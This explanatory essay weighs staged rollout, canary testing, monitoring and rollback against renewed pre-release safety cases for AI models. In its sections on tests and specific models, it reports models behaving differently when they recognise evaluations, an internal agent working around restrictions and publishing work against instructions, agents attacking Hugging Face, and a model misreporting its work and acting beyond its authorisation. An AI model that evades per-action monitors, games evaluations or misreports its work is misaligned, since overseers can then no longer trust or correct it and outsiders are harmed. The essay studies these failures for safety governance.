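# Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback as substitutes for renewed safety assurance before each AI release

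## How AI models are updated, watched and withdrawn

Software companies use staged rollout, monitoring and rollback to limit the damage from a faulty release. They give a change to a few users first, watch what happens, and return to the old version if something breaks. AI developers have adopted the same routine for the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They change those models so often that it is hard to complete a full safety argument before every change, which makes it tempting to rely on the routine instead.

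Most of these models are hosted, meaning that they run on the developer's servers and users reach them through a website, an app or an API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests). The developer can therefore replace the model overnight without anyone installing anything, and often without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, on 7 October 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 October. Different versions can also be in use at the same time. In the system card (the technical report that comes with a model) for its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI distinguishes the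 models by month because the July versions stayed in use in two of its products, Codex and Work.

### What changes in an update

The deepest changes are to the model itself. A developer starts with a base model, which has been trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and post-trains it into an assistant. At OpenAI this means fine-tuning on example answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. In that second stage the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how heavily each one counts shapes the finished model's behavior. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into a single new set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's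 output. Developers cannot easily remove one adjustment after the merge, so they reverse the whole update by serving the earlier weights again.

A developer can change much of what surrounds a model's weights without any training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers and block some of them. Tools such as web search or code execution let the model act outside the conversation. The developer can also change settings, such as how long the model reasons by default, and the servers and routing software that deliver its answers.

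The developer stores these components separately and combines them only when a request comes in, so it can reverse each one alone. This separation also lets Anthropic sell the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI has instead used new weights with existing safeguards, in the August update of GPT-5.6 and in the Luna version of 29 October.

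Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how changes to a product can be reversed separately. In March and April 2026 the company made three changes that affected Claude Code, its coding assistant, but not its API. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, then reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints that the product seemed less intelligent. On 26 March it shipped a change to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug made the clearing repeat at every turn until a fix on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, and removed it four days later after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

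Engineers can reverse the parts separately, but the parts affect one another. The short-answers instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which engineers removed an old workaround from the code that picks each next word because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. Some parts also take longer to change than others. During the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt in one night, while returning to the earlier model took around 24 hours.

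### Assurance and the vocabulary of release

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property such as acceptable safety. The usual way to present it is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where it operates. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks a safety case down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example safety case for hacking risks, in which the claim is that the model lacks the skills that would make the risk unacceptable.

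A safety case concerns one system in one use. When the system changes, somebody has to show that the old evidence still applies or gather new evidence, and frequent updates make this work hard to finish. Developers still do some of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the update of 7 October, reports evidence on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), mental health, factual errors, deception of users and many other topics. A safety case would add an argument that these results show the model is safe enough. Documentation can also appear after the release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on 27 October 2025 for an update that had been live since 3 October, though the company may have tested the update earlier.

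Ex-ante confidence is the confidence a developer has in a model before users have access to it. Alternatively, the developer can gain part of that confidence from the model's use after release.

In a staged rollout, the developer releases a change in steps to a growing share of users or traffic. In staged access, selected, trusted users get a model or capability before the general public does. Anthropic similarly verifies the organisations that may use Mythos 5.2, although a public release need not follow. In an A/B test, the developer gives two groups of users different versions over the same period and compares the results. OpenAI runs a small A/B test on a promising candidate model after its safety checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Live monitoring means collecting and analysing signals from a model in use, such as user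 feedback, flagged conversations and records of what AI agents have done.

Rollback returns traffic to an earlier version, the fallback version. Withdrawal ends access to a model, whether or not an earlier one replaces it, and much of it is routine. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists many retirement dates, after which requests to the old model generally fail. For some models, Google redirects requests instead. From 1 December 2026, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, which behaves differently, whereas a rollback would restore a familiar model.

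### The canary procedure

Detect-and-revert here means releasing a change, watching for harm and undoing the change if harm appears. Its most developed form is the canary deployment, which comes from web services. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Workbook, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation.

Engineers send the change to a small part of the service, the canary, and leave the rest, the control, unchanged. They pick a few metrics, perhaps a dozen at most, that best indicate problems users would notice. For a web service, the rate of failed requests and the response time are good choices, but processor load is a poor one because it can rise without hurting anyone, and operators learn to ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms. Engineers run the two groups over the same period, because comparing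 Monday's new version with Sunday's old one would mix up the effect of the change with the effect of the weekend.

If the canary's figures stay close to the control's, the engineers extend the change to a larger share of traffic and check again. If the figures diverge too far, the engineers pause, roll back or ask a colleague to investigate. The early stages are small and rely on coarse signals such as crashes, while later, larger stages can use metrics that need more data. Some teams keep the old version running on standby during the rollout, which is known as blue/green deployment. They can then roll back just by rerouting traffic, but running both versions takes twice the computing resources.

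Google's worked example is a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. Released to everybody at once, it breaks one request in five until someone fixes it. Suppose instead that the canary receives 5% of traffic and that the control hardly ever fails. The overall error rate is then

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.01,

or 1%. Damage is proportional to the share of traffic that meets the fault, so over the same length of time the canary does a twentieth of the harm of a full release, and it uses up correspondingly little of the error budget, the amount of failure that the service's own targets permit.

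The same dilution makes the fault hard to detect. Across the whole service the error rate is only 1%, which may be indistinguishable from everyday noise. The fault is visible only when the canary and control are measured separately (20% against almost nothing). The calculation also applies only to some kinds of harm. According to a footnote in the chapter, the analysis covers availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks. A user whose request fails is briefly annoyed and tries again, whereas a data leak is serious even if it reaches only one user in twenty.

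### Size, duration and frequency

A very small canary puts few people at risk, but its traffic may not be representative. Google observes that a service with similar requests needs less traffic for a representative sample than one with varied requests, and chatbot conversations are among the most varied. A larger canary gives a better sample but exposes more people to any fault. A longer one covers busy and quiet hours, weekdays and weekends, but it prolongs the exposure and delays the next release.

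How often a team releases limits how long each canary can last. A team with a new release every day cannot give each one a week-long canary unless it runs about seven at once. Google strongly advises against running more than one, because overlapping trials contaminate each other's signals and engineers lose track of the system's state when they need to reason about it quickly. Without overlap, twenty releases a day leave little more than an hour for each trial. Frequent updating made trials in use attractive, but it also reduces the time each trial has to detect problems. Google's partial answer is that frequent releases are smaller, so each is easier to reverse. This applies better to an edit to a system prompt than to a round of post-training that merges many adjustments into one set of weights.

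Even a canary release of sensible length tests a model only under the conditions present during the release. Anthropic, which also deploys to small "canary" groups first, had a routing fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. From 5 August the fault affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Any trial in the first three weeks would have measured the fault at one-twentieth of its peak rate.

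### Worse than before, or unsafe

A canary comparison can show that the new version is worse than the old one, but not that either is safe. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that Google built to evaluate hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The system returns a pass or a fail on the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?", and the article states that it does not try to establish absolute health.

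Comparing a release only with its predecessor therefore misses faults that both versions share, as well as slow declines. If a rule accepted any release whose error rate was at most 5% above its predecessor's, twenty releases that each used the full allowance would multiply the error rate by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, without one failed canary. Google's system carries a related risk because it learns what is normal from past releases. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a change the system has flagged, it eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it.

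Whether an update looks like an improvement depends on which earlier version it is compared with, as OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Luna show. Infobae reports that the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, and that its score on a test of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. However, it made fewer factual errors than the August model. These figures come from tests on fixed questions rather than from a canary, but canary results depend on the baseline in the same way. Neither comparison establishes how many errors are acceptable in a model that people consult about their health.

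In the chapter, Google tells engineers to check absolute measures as well as comparing the canary with the control, because both can deteriorate together. One such measure is a service level objective, a numerical target for how often the service must behave acceptably. Google also expects testing to have produced reasonable confidence that a release is safe before any canary begins, so the canary supplements testing in the field that invented it.

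People disagree about whether a developer needs less confidence in a new AI model's safety before release if it can monitor the model closely and withdraw it quickly. Those who think it does point out that no test reproduces real use, and that a small, short, reversible exposure does little harm. Their opponents answer that some harm happens before anyone notices it, or remains after the version that caused it is withdrawn. Others would give trusted users access first and keep the means of correction ready afterwards. Much of the dispute is about how many of the harms an AI model can do resemble a failed web request, which shows up at once in the error rate and stops when the old version is restored.

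## The case for relying on rollout, monitoring and reversal

OpenAI has made the best-known argument that releasing models helps to make them safe. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases a system, studies how people use it and builds what it learns into the safeguards for the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, OpenAI derives this policy from a view of how AI will progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at more or less any mental task.

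OpenAI now believes that AI progress is continuous and that the first AGI will be one point in a series of ever more useful systems. If so, each model gives developers early experience of problems that may be more serious in its successor, and gives everyone else time to adapt. On this view, OpenAI concludes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead went from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single jump, developers would learn little from today's systems about the one that mattered, and could only practise for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI writes that it did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release in full.

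Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and disputes this history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one. He says this was already iterative deployment and was not based on a belief in sudden jumps. Brundage objects to a burden of proof under which a developer keeps releasing models unless somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, not to iterative deployment itself.

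OpenAI does not propose to give up testing. In the same essay it accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, and that it might then limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model helped build. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists monitoring alongside sandboxes (closed environments for running a model), alignment work and blocking safeguards. Anyone who wants rollout and monitoring to replace a renewed safety case has to go further than OpenAI and show that renewing the case for each release is impractical or adds little.

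### Release intervals

The practical argument starts from the speed of releases. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

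Those figures cover the whole industry, but individual developers also release often. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, then versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. OpenAI's own list of releases shows a shorter gap, with GPT-6.1 Sol released on 29 September 2026, one week after GPT-6 Sol.

A team that needs two months for a safety case may therefore finish it after the developer has replaced the model. These dates don't show how long a good safety case takes, but there is evidence that the release schedule shortens testing. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo did not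 consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because it had so little time.

Developers choose their own schedules, though. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. The company took the extra time because it thought the problem was serious enough, even during what Bloomberg describes as a heated battle with Anthropic.

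### Small steps

Another argument for this approach is that frequent releases are smaller and easier to reverse, as Google points out, and engineers have fewer changes to check when something goes wrong. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that this describes OpenAI, because some of its systems could differ greatly from anything it had deployed before.

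Since then, average ability has mostly changed in small steps. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0, GPT-5.1 at 149.8, GPT-5.2 at 153.8, GPT-5.4 at 156.2 and GPT-5.5 at 158.6. No step is larger than four points, and the uncertainty around a single score is wider than that (GPT-5.2's range is 151.2 to 160.3).

However, a series of small gains can take a model past a threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls Critical. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 as plausible past jumps in capability. He expects worse jumps, in which existing safety measures stop working just as failures become more dangerous. He still supports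 iterative deployment for now, as long as developers also use it to learn when to stop.

Trager's objection therefore limits the argument to minor updates, but a developer may not know beforehand which updates are minor, and an index score is not enough to identify them. Supporters can fairly reply that a large step is also hard to assess before release, because tests have serious weaknesses.

### What tests miss

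Somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. Testers also tend to pick difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate in a test does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examined whether results on the company's "Challenging Prompts" predicted what happened after release. These prompts are real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 in real use. The tests predicted the right direction in seven of them, about as often as chance. Such tests are still useful for finding out how a model behaves under pressure, which is their main purpose.

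Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be identifiable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

By October 2025, testers could no longer assume that a model would behave the same way if it recognised a test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deceived less in its tests partly because it knew it was being tested. Models have recognised tests more often since then. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and the figure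 rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes the rate for Meta's Muse Spark as the highest Apollo had observed up to then.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 about Anthropic's newest models come closer to showing how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much.

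peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change directly. The experiment used a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs added a line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, ordinary tests will make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is.

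Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets during simulated hacking exercises, but Astra often considered that the exercise might be fake, and the institute could not tell how far this influenced the attacks. If a model attacks only targets it correctly believes are simulated, it is less dangerous than its test results suggest.

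Supporters of detect-and-revert conclude that a developer has to watch a model among real users to learn how it behaves there, since more recognisable tests would repeat the same error. That conclusion is sound, but it also weakens the first step of a rollout, because the developer relies on those tests to decide whether the model is safe enough for its first users.

### The long-running model of 2026

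OpenAI's strongest example is an internal deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored its use. The model then misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

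The failures came from the new model's persistence. Earlier models stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Safety controls that approved or blocked one action at a time were poorly suited to this behavior, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

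OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, which the model had been bad at, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session until the user has checked it.

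Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers must therefore combine tests with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

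This is good evidence that limited use can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, since OpenAI gives no detection rates and was judging its own safeguards after only a few weeks. The users were also employees under close observation, a much less demanding test than a public release. Even so, the pause did not undo everything, because in one case the model had published work outside the company against its instructions, and outsiders had used the ideas before OpenAI took the work down.

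OpenAI applied some of the lessons to its next model, Astra. It based its monitoring of Astra's public use on the system it runs internally. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it also built a test that offers a similar temptation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that the test covers two planted targets in unusually hard exercises and that this result does not show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

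### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI also uses past deployment to test a model before release. It takes recent conversations with the current model, strips out identifying details, deletes the last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders search the new answers for misbehaviour and count how often each kind occurs, and the company uses these counts as a forecast. After the release, it runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

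Williams and colleagues tried replay on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

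The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average, although it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed substantially. Replay would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Its one bad miss was on the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, where it forecast a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

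Replay partly solves the problem of test recognition, because the material comes from real users. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Hiding the test from coding agents is harder, because another model has to imitate the files and services they work with. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

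Few people outside the developers can check such results, because the conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of 100,000 older chats, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. Old conversations, whether private or public, also cannot contain requests that people will make only once a model can do something new. The researchers warn that their results do not show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, so the method is most reliable for the small steps that Trager had in mind.

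Rare failures are the other gap. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that a million replays will include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or less than one in ten. Real use is vastly larger. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT every week, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. If each of them had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 120 times. Live monitoring would have 120 chances to notice it, and about 120 people would already have met it.

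## The case for confidence before anyone is exposed

The opposing view starts with the 120 or so people who experience the rare failure before anyone can fix it. On this view, a developer should have good grounds for thinking a model safe enough before anyone uses it, and should keep monitoring and rollback as a backup. Several separate arguments support this position, and answering one does not answer the others.

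### Consent

At OpenAI's 2023 developer conference, chief executive Sam Altman called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address AI's safety problems. In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company saying the same about a drug with known safety problems. Nobody would take such an announcement seriously. Drug companies must test a product on volunteers who know the risks, then make a case that it is safe and effective before selling it for general use. Mizrahi wants AI companies to carry the same burden of proof. A canary deployment reduces the number of people exposed, but does not by itself require their consent.

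Mizrahi also mentions that drug companies run further trials after approval, to study long-term effects and a larger population. His comparison therefore supports monitoring after release as well as proof before it. Volunteers may also not represent the public well, because a chatbot's effects depend on what people ask it, and people who know they are testing it may ask different things. His claim that gradual release does nothing about known safety problems is too strong, since OpenAI did find and reduce faults in its long-running model through limited use. If an update fixes a fault, delaying it leaves users exposed to that fault without their consent.

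A developer could answer much of this objection by inviting people to join a trial and telling them the risks, but it cannot do that for bystanders. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to the exercise in which OpenAI's agents attacked it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's view that a lab should train its models only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses, and that if this is difficult, it is the lab's problem. thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI paid for the damage and could easily afford to. This replaces consent with compensation, which works only if money can repair the damage.

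### Losses that happen once

Rollback cannot help with a harm that is complete after one occurrence, such as the data leaks that Google leaves out of its canary calculation. For harms like these, a canary also gives less protection than the calculation suggests. Suppose an update gives each of ten million users a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a disaster. With a full release, the disaster is almost certain. With 5% of users, the chance that it happens at least once is

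1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000 ≈ 0.39.

A twentieth of the exposure still leaves a 39% chance of a disaster that no rollback can undo.

OpenAI itself makes an exception for such cases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking abilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". These include abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level in one of these areas, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, the requirement also applies during development.

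Supporters of detect-and-revert can sensibly accept this exception and rely on monitoring for everything else, but the exception has grown. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, reached Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. An update to either one changes a system that already needs the stricter treatment. To release it on monitoring alone, OpenAI would first have to do some safety assurance, showing that the update leaves the dangerous abilities and their safeguards much as they were.

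### The incentive to look

A developer that finds a fault before release has to delay the release. If the fault appears later, some of the harm falls on users and outsiders, and the developer can undo the update. A developer that trusts its rollback therefore has less reason to search hard beforehand, and competition weakens that incentive further. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it lost ground by pausing its most advanced training in September 2026 without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee, so the people who decide whether to delay a release are also those whom the delay would hurt.

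However, a bad release also harms the developer. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party. A developer that expects lawsuits and angry customers has a reason to test before release, even if it trusts its rollback.

Requiring proof of safety before release also creates a bad incentive. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to do. A developer under pressure to release can neglect the search for faults whether it must prove safety beforehand or relies on staged rollout, monitoring and rollback. It would help to give that search to someone who gains nothing from an early release.

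### Silence as evidence

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an update contains a dangerous fault. It releases the update to a few users and its monitors raise no alarm. If the monitors would catch such a fault 90% of the time, and never raise a false alarm, the chance that the fault is there falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4%. But if nobody thought to look for this kind of harm and the monitors would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to

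(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

A week without alerts looks the same to the developer whether its monitors have a 90% or a 10% chance of detecting a fault. The developer may know roughly how well they detect a familiar fault, but it has little basis for choosing between those figures when the fault is unfamiliar. A longer trial helps little if the monitors measure the wrong thing.

Feakins and colleagues find the same weak inference in existing work on AI safety cases, much of which presents a system as safe because the developer cannot find problems with it. In aviation, they write, systems are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and the absence of crashes during tests is only part of the argument.

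This objection weakens the case for testing before release at least as much as the case for monitoring. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that even skilled testers can't draw out a model's abilities and risks as thoroughly as the internet will after release. He concludes that developers should set their limits on the assumption that other people will get further than their testers did. Supporters of detect-and-revert take the same weakness as a reason to rely on real use. The aircraft comparison is also hard to apply to language models, because engineers can explain why a wing holds, whereas much of a model's behaviour comes out of training without anyone having designed it.

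### What safety engineers expect before operation

Safety engineers start work long before the system is finished. According to Feakins and colleagues, they first define the system and where it will operate, then list its hazards, which are the possible sources of harm. They estimate each hazard's risk by combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. They remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe. They track this work in a hazard log.

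Some risk always remains, and a risk owner has to accept it or work to reduce it further. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when more effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The safety case connects this work to a claim. Feakins and colleagues sketch one for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), whose top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The claims below it address two dangers. The model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it only appears to share its developers' aims. The argument for each covers development, deployment and the period after release, with evidence for every claim.

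The reasoning about weapons might go as follows. The training data contain dangerous knowledge, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse harmful requests, but imperfectly, so the developer adds another technique to catch some of what gets through. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, and the owner may knowingly accept that too. Monitoring a release would not by itself record who accepted the risk, or why.

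Feakins and colleagues criticise the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues because it places evidence directly under a claim, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. That argument is important for a developer that updates often, because engineers can use it to see which results from an earlier model a change undermines and repeat only those tests.

The proposal is only an illustration, and no developer has used it to assess a real model. AI developers also lack the kind of established standards that define what a carmaker has to show, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative safety methods to work poorly on systems as complex and uncertain as AI. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity is effectively infinite and the usual risk calculation stops being useful. Safety engineers expect the safety case to last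 until the system retires, with monitoring as part of it, so they object only to starting assurance at release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to TheWrap. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, she said that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

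If OpenAI had relied on rollback, users would have met these faults first. Rollback also depends partly on user complaints, and a user who receives a false report of an agent's work may see no reason to complain. OpenAI might still have caught the false reports by comparing them with its records of the agent's actions.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes it knows sometimes fail. The comparison fits this case because OpenAI had found the fault, and it knew to look for it after the failures of its long-running model earlier that year. The episode is good evidence that a check before release can stop a familiar fault, but we can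 learn little from it about faults that nobody has met yet.

The size of the avoided harm is also unknown because, as Baronchelli notes, the information OpenAI released does not show how likely this model was to hurt anyone. OpenAI described internal tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor, a comparison closer to a canary test than to a full safety case. The choice was also voluntary. Altman treated it as a normal part of business, while Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed it but wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

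OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. A good score on those tests would then be weaker evidence than before, and OpenAI would need to show that the improvement holds outside those tests.

### Safety cases for training runs

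OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The company had already applied the idea once, in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

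The guidelines try to prevent safety that exists only on paper. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing all the affected runs. The dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI, however.

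thezvi's summary of the guidelines also includes the ability to roll back, so OpenAI treats reversal as one part of the case. He calls the full version a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of it would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

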